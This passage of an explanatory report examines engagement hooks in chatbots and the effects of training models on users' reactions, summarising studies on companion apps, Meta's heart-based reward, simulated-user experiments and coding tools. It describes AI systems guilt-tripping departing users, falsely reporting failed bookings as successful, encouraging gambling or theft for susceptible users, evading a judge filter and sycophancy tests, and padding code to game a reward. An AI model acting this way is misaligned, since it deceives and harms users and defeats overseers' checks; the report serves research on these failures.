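Teasers show up in the logs as longer conversations with many very short user messages, such as "yes" or "what is it?". They may also lower the reaction rate, because each extra exchange adds a reply to the denominator. A team that looked only at messages per user would conclude that the release was popular.

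### Appeals when the user says goodbye

The strongest evidence that such endings work comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% in two other collections. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so a company that responds to them reaches its most engaged users.

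They then tested six apps, running 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a scripted goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the answer. Two of the researchers judged whether each answer used emotional manipulation, for example by making the user feel guilty or by ignoring the goodbye. The share that did was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai, 13.5% for Chai, which has trained its models for longer conversations, and zero for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

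The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish; over all six apps it is 31%. The abstract also refers to "1,200 real farewells", although no real user was leaving. More importantly, the audit can't show why the chatbots behaved this way. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and users create the characters on Character.ai. Some may be clingy because their creators wrote them that way. De Freitas and colleagues point out that the apps earn money from engagement, which gives the companies a motive to leave such behaviour in place but doesn't prove that they designed it.

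An experiment with 1,161 people tested the effect on behaviour. Each person chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, chose a goodbye message from a list and received one of six replies at random. After that they could leave or go on for up to ten minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. (The neutral reply was a little colder in the second study.)

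| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Teaser: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

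Every appeal kept people longer than the neutral goodbye, and the teaser worked best. After the teaser, people sent about sixteen times as many messages, averaging about five words each, but stayed only six times as long (82 seconds). A team could therefore make the teaser look more effective to its managers by reporting messages instead of time.

The teaser kept people talking without making the conversation more enjoyable. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, compared it with the neutral goodbye after conversations of 5 and 15 minutes. After the longer conversations, curiosity averaged 68 out of 100 with the teaser and 52 without it, while enjoyment averaged 57 and 58. The results were similar after five minutes, so the teaser worked even without a long relationship. The researchers also read 250 of the continued conversations from the first experiment. Three quarters of the users had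 repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were replying just to be polite.

The last column of the table shows that guilt and physical restraint made people want to quit, so a company that tracked cancellations might notice the damage. The teaser had no significant effect on the intention to quit, complain to others or sue, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. An A/B test of the teaser could therefore show higher engagement and no harm on any guardrail metric. The evidence is limited because it measures stated intentions after a single exchange with an invented app. People who see a teaser every day may tire of it, as the Reddit complaints suggest some do.

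### When a follow-up helps

None of the replies in these experiments offered the user anything useful, so the results don't count against follow-up questions in general. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) argues for smoother conversations. It promises fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and says that tone and flow decide whether ChatGPT feels helpful, even when benchmarks don't measure them. It doesn't defend teasers, and a "dead end" could just as well be a needless refusal, but the general point is reasonable, since helping someone well can require follow-up questions, as it does for a doctor.

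A columnist whose article appears on longform.social liked the "if you want" offers at the end of answers because readers can easily skip them, and accepted them more often than not, but also jokingly called them mind manipulation. People would be expected to accept both useful offers and effective hooks frequently, and "if you want" can introduce either, so neither the acceptance rate nor the wording is enough to distinguish them.

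A useful check is to write out what the assistant would reply if the user said yes, and then ask why the answer didn't include it. The assistant may need a fact that only the user has, such as whether her hair is fine or thick. Or the extra material may be long and of interest to only some people, such as a packing list based on travel advice. Neither reason applies to the stylists' mistake, which would fit in a sentence and be useful to everyone who asks about that haircut. The ending also conceals what it offers, so the user can't judge whether it's worth her time.

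The same idea works as an experiment with three versions of the assistant. The first has no closing lines, the second has them, and the third puts whatever they promise into the original answer. Suppose users of the first version solve their problem 60% of the time and send 3.0 messages on average. If users of the second version send 3.9 messages but still solve their problem 60% of the time, the closing lines are hooks. If they send 3.9 messages and the solve rate rises to 66%, the closing lines lead to something useful. But if the third version also reaches 66%, with only 3.1 messages, the assistant was holding back help to get another message. The team has to judge whether a problem was solved by something other than thumbs or engagement, such as whether the user's code runs.

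An assistant should need a stronger reason to add something after the user says goodbye. "Before you go, you haven't submitted the refund form" starts with the same words as the teaser, but it tells the user everything she needs, so she can leave without replying.

### Rules and investigations

Governments have started to regulate these techniques, mostly for companion chatbots and for children. China's rules address goodbyes most directly. Since July 15, 2026, providers have had to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The rule protects adults as well as minors, and the teaser in the experiment would probably break it. But it covers only services with continuing emotional interaction and excludes work assistants and question-answering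 tools. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know that a companion's user is a minor or direct the product at minors. Its examples include simulated loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave, and excessive praise meant to prolong use. "I exist solely for you" clearly falls under this. A teaser about a haircut probably doesn't, because the prohibited techniques are ones that start or prolong an emotional relationship. Oregon has a similar law. California's companion law is weaker on this point, as Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes, although it does require companies to suggest a break every three hours to users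 they know are minors.

New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, goes further. From January 1, 2027, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars companies from offering a dozen "unsafe" features to minors or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. These include flattery, sycophancy, emotional appeals and engagement optimisation that overrides a chatbot's safety guardrails. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A teaser that contains no flattery and overrides no guardrail may still be legal.

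The New York definition covers any generative AI system that gives continuing, adaptive responses in natural language, with exemptions for narrow uses such as customer service. The Business Council (2026), an employers' association, objected to an earlier draft because its definition included tutoring and homework tools. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation that settles whether the final version covers general assistants. Its wording seems to include them. If it does, a reply style that earns thumbs-up clicks by flattering people could become a legal problem as well as a measurement problem.

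General assistants already face investigations under older consumer protection laws. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena demands records on how the company keeps users engaged and asks about sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in order to build trust, and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders. No court has ruled on the claims. A company's own A/B tests could become evidence in such cases, particularly if a report recommends launching a version because users found it harder to leave.

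## Training a model on users' ratings

Two studies show how training on users' ratings can change a model. Meta used heart reactions from real users of Meta AI, while another group of researchers used simulated users, some of whom gave high ratings to harmful advice.

### The case for users' ratings

Most assistants learn from paid annotators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of replies under written guidelines, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Han and colleagues, who ran the Meta study, object that annotators aren't the people the assistant is for. An annotator can check whether a reply about a breakup follows the guidelines but can't know whether it comforted the person who asked. Users' ratings are also free and keep coming in. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll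 and colleagues, 2024), which reports the study with simulated users, adds that companies could use such ratings to train continuously and to adapt a model to each person.

Users mostly rate one reply at a time, whereas annotators compare replies side by side. A user's heart may therefore depend as much on the question, the user's mood or a good answer three messages earlier as on the reply itself.

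To see how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of annotators' comparisons, discarded one reply from each pair and labelled the other as good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap nearly closed with more than 100,000 examples. However, every label came from someone who had compared two replies to the same prompt. The test didn't include users who give a heart because the conversation is ending, which proved to be a problem on Meta AI.

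### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues considered hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction, which they measured by retention. To test that link, they estimated how the share of replies a new user reacted to on the first day related to the odds of that user still being active in the second week, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

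People who already like the assistant probably give more hearts and also come back, so the link doesn't show that hearts make people stay. Even if it were causal, the effect in the experiment would be tiny. Hearts appear on 0.1% of replies, so a rise of ten percentage points is a hundred times the usual rate. The most successful version of the model raised the rate by 0.028 percentage points, which on the same estimate would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. The paper doesn't report retention for the versions it tested.

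Han and colleagues next trained a reward model to predict hearts. They used a million examples, each with up to ten earlier turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the reply and a label showing whether the reply got a heart. They included far more hearts than normal, so that 100,000 of the examples had one. At the natural rate, collecting that many takes about 100 million replies, so only a company of Meta's size has plenty of hearts to train on.

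On 5,000 later conversations, the heart model ranked replies that had received a heart above those that hadn't about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to proper refusals, because users seldom give them hearts. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers left those examples in and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate. They expected the heart model to be useful mainly for tone and style.

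Han and colleagues then checked whether the heart model could predict how users would react to a new version of the assistant. They had ten earlier versions, none of them trained to earn hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts. They averaged the model's scores for each version and compared the averages with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. Ten versions are few, but even the lower end of a 95% confidence interval would be about 0.8. The researchers concluded that Meta could use the score to help decide which versions to release, alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

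### What more hearts cost

For the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, starting from a model that already followed instructions. All three versions had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward based on annotators' preferences and 0.3 on a safety reward. They differed only in the weight on the heart model, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

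| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart rate compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals in testing | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gain for the aggressive version is well above zero, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%. The interval for the moderate version runs from under 1% to 19%, assuming that reactions to different prompts are independent. Correcting for repeated reactions from the same person, using the illustrative figures given earlier, would make the moderate gain statistically insignificant.

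Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary, but the differences between scores are more meaningful. If the scores kept the scale used in training, the loss is noticeable but limited, since annotators would prefer a typical baseline reply to a typical reply from the aggressive version about 56% of the time, and to one from the moderate version about 52% of the time.

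Some of the fall in the score may well come from the difference in taste between annotators and users, which was the reason for using hearts. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people may want cheerfulness. But both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and some of the aggressive version's replies were bad by anyone's standards.

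### How the model learned to say goodbye

In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the assistant said goodbye almost every time.

Users often give a heart when a good conversation ends, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to have one. The help that pleased the user may have come several messages earlier, but the heart was on the farewell, so the heart model learned to score farewells highly.

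Training then amplified the pattern. For each prompt, the main model wrote four replies, and the highest-scoring one went into the next update. Suppose 0.72% of replies contain a farewell, and a reply with a farewell always outscores one without. The chance that at least one of four replies contains a farewell is 1 − (1 − 0.0072)⁴, or about 2.8%, so one round of selection could nearly quadruple the share. (The aggressive version also ended at 2.8%, but that is a coincidence, since it went through thousands of updates and replies with farewells didn't always score highest.) Each update makes farewells more common among the next four replies, which makes them more likely to be selected again.

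A penalty for moving too far from the starting model and the helpfulness reward both limited this. The helpfulness reward had less influence than its large weight suggests, because each reward model scored replies only to its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model therefore couldn't mark down an early goodbye when the prompt came from the heart set.

"Bye" was the most visible symptom, but it explains little of the gain in hearts. If farewells doubled the chance of a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the heart rate. The other 26 points must have come from something else, most likely the sunnier tone. Banning the word would therefore preserve nearly all of the extra hearts, and probably most of the loss in helpfulness.

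The heart model went on predicting hearts well. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, both within the margin of error of the live results. Among the ten earlier versions, one that collected more hearts on its farewells may simply have had more conversations that ended well. Training on hearts weakened this link by producing the farewell without the good conversation. The heart model's 0.95 correlation with hearts could not reveal the problem, because it didn't measure whether hearts reflected help. A team that released versions based on the heart model's score alone would have chosen the aggressive one.

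This resembles the over-optimisation curve described earlier, in which the proxy keeps rising while a better measure falls. Han and colleagues dealt with it by trying several weights and favouring the moderate one, although that version also said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, so that a minimum helpfulness score would replace the weighting.

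Another team at Meta gave users' reactions a smaller role. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 generations of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from trained annotators, because they found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering. They built models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation, but kept only the predictions of thumbs-up and continuing, which they used to select training examples. They call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. Their work ran from January 2024 to September 2025 and overlapped with the heart experiment, so their choice wasn't necessarily a reaction to the goodbyes.

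### Learning from single thumbs

A company can also train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without building a reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this in *KTO*, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It needs only replies labeled good or bad, and each reply can answer a different prompt. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

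For each rated reply, let r be the logarithm of how much more likely the reply has become since training began. Let z be the reference point, which is roughly the average of that quantity over the model's replies in general. With equal weights on good and bad examples, KTO adjusts the model to maximise the average of

σ(β(r − z)) for replies with a thumbs-up, and σ(β(z − r)) for replies with a thumbs-down,

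where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β controls how quickly the values level off. In plain words, KTO makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, relative to how much the model has changed overall. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the reference point discourages crude changes, because a change that raises r for everything raises z as well and gains nothing.

KTO's value curve levels off at both ends, which matters when clicks are noisy. With β = 1 and z = 0, making an approved reply about seven times as likely raises its value from 0.50 to 0.88, and another factor of seven adds only 0.10. The curve is just as flat at the low end, so KTO learns little from a reply whose label strongly contradicts what the model has already learned. This helps when someone presses the wrong thumb, but not when a group of users consistently approves of something harmful, because their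 labels agree with each other.

KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains on pairs, in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test it still did so after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good examples. They recommend weighting the rarer label so that the good examples, in total, count 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. In the Google logs described earlier, complaints outnumbered praise by about seven to one, so each piece of praise would count roughly 7 to 10 times as much as each complaint.

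### Users who reward bad advice

The worst visible result of Meta's experiment was that the assistant said goodbye too soon. Williams and colleagues used KTO to test whether training on users' ratings could make a model behave more harmfully than that. They could not responsibly give such a model to real people with gambling problems, so they used language models to simulate the users.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, such as a nurse who is spending her savings on lottery tickets. In each round, the assistant (usually Llama 3 8B) held a large number of conversations, and a second model put itself in the user's place and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of the conversations got a thumbs-up, the bottom sixteenth got a thumbs-down, and the rest got no label. The researchers trained the assistant on the labels with KTO and started the next round with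 the new version. They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What the user brings | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A temptation to drink, gamble, steal or hurt someone | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking assistance | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, which the booking tool always fails to book | Report success, or talk the user out of booking |
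| Action advice | Doubts about whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Leave out the risks and nudge the user to go ahead |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Llama 3 8B had already been through safety training, and before the experiment it rarely did any of these things, except in some of the action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. One simulated user was a pharmacist who had thought of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained assistant called this "a temporary loan" and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory so no one would notice.

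The booking results show most clearly how an honest rating can reward a lie. The simulated user couldn't see that the tool had failed. The user tended to rate the assistant badly for admitting the error and was pleased when it claimed success. A real traveller would find out that the booking had failed only at the airport, long after rating the reply. Some replies avoided the subject by asking for more details, and others raised doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

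At first, all the simulated users rewarded the harmful behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy conversations, where many people would appreciate being told a hard truth. So the researchers added independent-minded users who rated good advice highly, and reduced the susceptible users to as little as 2% of the total. The assistant learned to encourage the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. It was about as harmful to the susceptible users as when they made up a much larger share.

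The assistant could see a profile of each user, including traits such as being easily persuaded by the chatbot, so it could give the susceptible users and the other 98% what each group rewarded. If everyone had been rating the same reply in the same situation, the majority would have outvoted the susceptible users. The assistant can tailor its replies this way even when the profiles don't mention gullibility. In another test, the susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the assistant learned the harmful behaviour even faster. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made it more careful.

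When susceptible users and other users started with identical messages, the assistant could tell them apart only as the conversation went on, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. Hiding user profiles during training is therefore not a reliable fix, because the assistant can pick up clues from the conversation and may also harm users outside the susceptible group.

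In a forum post about the study, the researchers suggest that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share, provided that the model can distinguish them from other users. If so, the problem doesn't shrink as a product gains users. A product with 100 million users has 100,000 people in its most susceptible 0.1%, although only some of them will ever rate a response.

### Safety data and a judge model

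Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they mixed standard safety examples into every round of training to maintain the assistant's good behaviour. This reduced the harm slightly in some settings, but not by much, even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data. This is probably because general safety examples include nothing like a particular kind of user asking for permission to gamble, so the assistant could learn from both the examples and such users' feedback without conflict.

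In the second, another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful before training. The researchers tried several versions of this filter. One used a simple instruction, another a list of principles, and a third a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. A fourth used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well everywhere, and filtering failed in two ways.

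In the booking setting, the judge missed much of the problem, even though it was told that the user couldn't see the tool and that hiding errors was deceptive. The filter stopped the assistant from reporting false bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which got past the judge and still avoided a bad rating. This may be worse for users, because they eventually discover a false booking, but if they decide not to travel, they may never learn that the tool was broken.

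In therapy conversations, the judge caught most of the harmful examples, but the assistant became harmful anyway. Suppose a user who is trying to stop drinking says she has had a terrible week. One reply suggests calling a friend. Another says that anyone would want a drink after such a week. Neither is clearly harmful, so the judge passes both, but the user rates the second one higher. From many such pairs, the assistant can learn that more permissive replies get higher ratings, and become more permissive than any reply it saw in training. By the end, the judge was rejecting nearly all the therapy conversations, but the assistant kept producing more of them.

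Removing the worst examples therefore isn't enough if the ratings of the remaining ones are all biased in the same direction. A team that uses such a filter should at least track how much it removes. If the share of rejected conversations keeps rising from round to round, the model is learning the behaviour that the filter was supposed to keep out, and the team should stop training and find out why.

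### Why the sycophancy tests missed it

A company would normally run standard tests on a model like this before release. Williams and colleagues ran two common tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. In the first sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions, some with a hint such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and researchers measure how much the hint lowers its accuracy. In the second, the model comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, and researchers check whether its comments become kinder when the user claims to like the work.

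The scores often hardly changed after training, even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful behaviour. In therapy talk with 2% susceptible users, the trained model's scores no longer differed from the original model's. In action advice, measured sycophancy fell while the harmful behaviour increased. Adding safety data to therapy talk improved the scores without making the assistant much safer with susceptible users, so a company that tried this could easily believe it had worked.

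The tests failed to detect the behaviour because they contain none of the cues that trigger it. An assistant can learn to encourage gamblers who seem easily led without changing how it answers quiz questions. The harm did spread to some new situations. For instance, a model trained on action advice lied about bookings it had never seen in training. But the quiz and poem tests were too different from the training conversations. A reader of the forum post proposed running the tests with a susceptible user's profile attached. One of the researchers expected this to produce much worse scores and said they would try it.

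A judge model can catch open encouragement of drinking or theft if it reads replies to the kinds of conversations used in training. But only the company has those conversations, so an outside evaluator would have to request them or guess which users to imitate. Asking the model to reason before it answers didn't help much either. In one test, the trained model was given background information that thousands of doctors were sure methamphetamine would kill the user, but it still wrote in its private reasoning that taking the drug was in the user's interest because "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". A reviewer looking for an admission of bad intent would usually have found only sincere-sounding concern.

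### How much simulated users can show

The experiment's design arguably made this outcome almost inevitable. If researchers instruct a model to play someone who wants permission to gamble, and then train an assistant on that person's approval, the assistant will learn to give permission. In the action-advice scenario, the simulated users had a good experience after acting harmfully, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

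The researchers reply that their argument depends only on a few real people sometimes rewarding bad advice, not on typical users doing so. There are several reasons to expect such people: users like to hear that they are right, they rate advice before its consequences arrive, they can't see everything an assistant does, and some want to train it to misbehave. This is a good answer to the claim that such training is harmless, but it doesn't show how often the harm would occur. The researchers chose the 2% figure themselves and decided what the susceptible users would reward, and real users' ratings are surely less consistent.

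Williams and colleagues also cited a study with real people, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which people had a few minutes to judge answers to reading and programming questions. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. Williams and colleagues argued that users should be even easier to mislead than annotators, because a model learns more about the person it is talking to.

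That support has since weakened, partly because of work by Carroll, who co-led the simulated-user study. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the original study's code. They found that in the reading task, the code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The code gave the reward model none of the story, so the model being trained had more to gain from sounding right than from being right. With the full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

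The critics repeated only one of the experiments and didn't redo the human judgements. When they kept the newer model and cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell, so the cuts can't have been the only cause of the original result. In the forum version of the critique, the original researchers reply that people who check an AI's work often have no time to read a long source, and that training software commonly cuts long texts. This justifies the set-up as a model of rushed supervision, but the study is now weak evidence about well-built training. The critics accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products, presumably referring to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

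Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) also used simulated users in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They adapted three of the four settings, leaving out the bookings, and trained 11 models ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were susceptible. They measured how much more harmful each model became with susceptible users than with the others.

Larger models were less harmful in one setting and more harmful in two. The rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84 in therapy talk, +0.81 in action advice and +0.72 in political questions. Further tests traced the reversal to features of the settings, such as whether the assistant's instructions cast it as a therapist and whether it had to infer the user's weakness from the way the user wrote. In therapy talk, the larger models often earned high ratings with warm replies that didn't encourage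 the user's habit, so a model can sometimes win susceptible users' approval and still give them good advice. But a company can't assume that a larger model will please these users without harming them. All 11 models are small by current standards, and the pattern may not hold for the largest ones.

Eshuijs and colleagues also tested whether a model's safety scores before training predicted how harmful it would become. Most didn't, but the exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted the harm well in action advice, where the assistant had to guess what the user wanted to hear. It didn't predict the harm in therapy talk, where the profile stated the user's weakness. A good sycophancy score before training is therefore some reassurance, but only for certain kinds of conversation.

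The training method also mattered. Williams and colleagues compared conversations across many prompts and kept those with the highest and lowest ratings, so one unusually harmful reply with a high rating could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues had the model write five replies to the same prompt and reinforced the better ones. A model that almost never writes a harmful reply then has almost nothing harmful to reinforce, so its earlier safety training gives it some protection. The protection disappeared when the model was trained on replies that its current version had not written. Logs of rated replies have this problem, because many of the replies will have come from older versions of the assistant by the time a company trains on them. The company would keep more of the protection if it used the logs to train a reward model and had the current assistant write fresh replies,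 although the reward model would still carry over any bias in the clicks.

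## Training a model on what users do

A developer may click thumbs-up on a piece of code and delete it a minute later. Companies that make coding tools can record the deletion, and some train their models on such data. Nearly every user produces it, because a developer has to accept or ignore each suggestion to carry on working, so the company doesn't depend on the few people who rate responses. But a model can learn to game measures of behaviour too, as two coding tools and a companion app show.

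Both coding tools come from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The editor has since become Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

### Teaching Cursor Tab when to show nothing

Cursor Tab predicts a developer's next edit as she types. She presses Tab to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. Wrong suggestions distract her, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

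Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain their method with a simple reward. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows only suggestions above that threshold. The average reward is 0.05 for a suggestion with a 30% chance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance. To set a different threshold t, a team would set the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection.

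This reward is harder to game than the accept rate, which is the share of shown suggestions that developers accept. Suppose a model could make 100 suggestions, 50 with an 80% chance of acceptance and 50 with a 30% chance. If it shows them all, developers accept 55, for an accept rate of 55% and a total reward of 30. If it shows only the 50 with an 80% chance, they accept 40. The accept rate rises to 80%, but the reward falls to 27.5 and developers lose 15 suggestions they would have used.

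The simple reward also has a weakness, because it is the same for one accepted line as for ten. A ten-line suggestion with a 50% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.25. If the same code is split into ten one-line suggestions, each with a 60% chance of acceptance, the average total is 3.5. In practice, Cursor uses a more complicated reward that accounts for the suggestion's size.

The training method works properly only on data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a version, collects reactions to it, updates the model and repeats. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor handled over 400 million requests a day, so it had plenty of data even for such short rounds.

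The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, developers accepted only about 1% more suggestions from Tab than before, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.011.

Developers did get fewer interruptions. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and developers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept 303, so the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. That is an improvement, but readers could easily take "28% higher accept rate" to mean that Tab had become 28% more useful.

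GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, has a similar feature called next edit suggestions. GitHub published A/B results for three releases in 2025, each compared with the version then in use. The last column applies the same multiplication, again assuming relative changes:

| Release | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
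| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April release had the smallest rise in accept rate but the largest rise in accepted suggestions. GitHub then made the model suggest less often because developers had complained about too many suggestions, so the later figures don't mean the model got worse. A team should report suggestions shown, accepted and rejected as separate counts to make the trade-off visible.

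### What an accepted suggestion is worth

Accepting a suggestion shows that it looked useful enough to try, but the developer may still delete it or rewrite most of it. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) therefore proposes a stricter "strong acceptance" rate, which came to 49.1% for Lightspeed, a tool that writes scripts for managing servers. Rejected suggestions can also help. A developer who has forgotten the name of a function may see it in a suggestion with the wrong arguments, reject the suggestion and type the line correctly.

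GitHub originally trained Copilot to maximise its acceptance rate. *The road to better completions* explains that this can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so GitHub also began to count the characters that developers accept and keep. But an early version trained by reinforcement learning padded its completions with comments. A count of kept characters might reward this padding, because comments don't stop a program from running and developers have little reason to remove them. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

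*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) compared usage data from about 2,000 Copilot users with a survey of how productive they felt. The rate at which users accepted suggestions predicted their answers better than any measure of whether the accepted code stayed unchanged for up to ten minutes. However, the correlation was only 0.24, so the acceptance rate explained about 6% of the variation in the answers.

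The survey answers are also a questionable standard, because developers can misjudge their own productivity. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still overestimated how much it had helped.

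The slowdown finding is out of date. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. It still regards developers' own estimates as unreliable. The acceptance rate may therefore partly measure how productive a tool makes people feel.

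### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits many parts of a program, so Cursor can observe more than whether the developer pressed a key. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures of the agent's work. The first, "Keep Rate", is the fraction of its changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. The second uses a language model to judge the work from the user's next message. Moving on to another feature suggests the work was good, while pasting in an error report suggests it wasn't.

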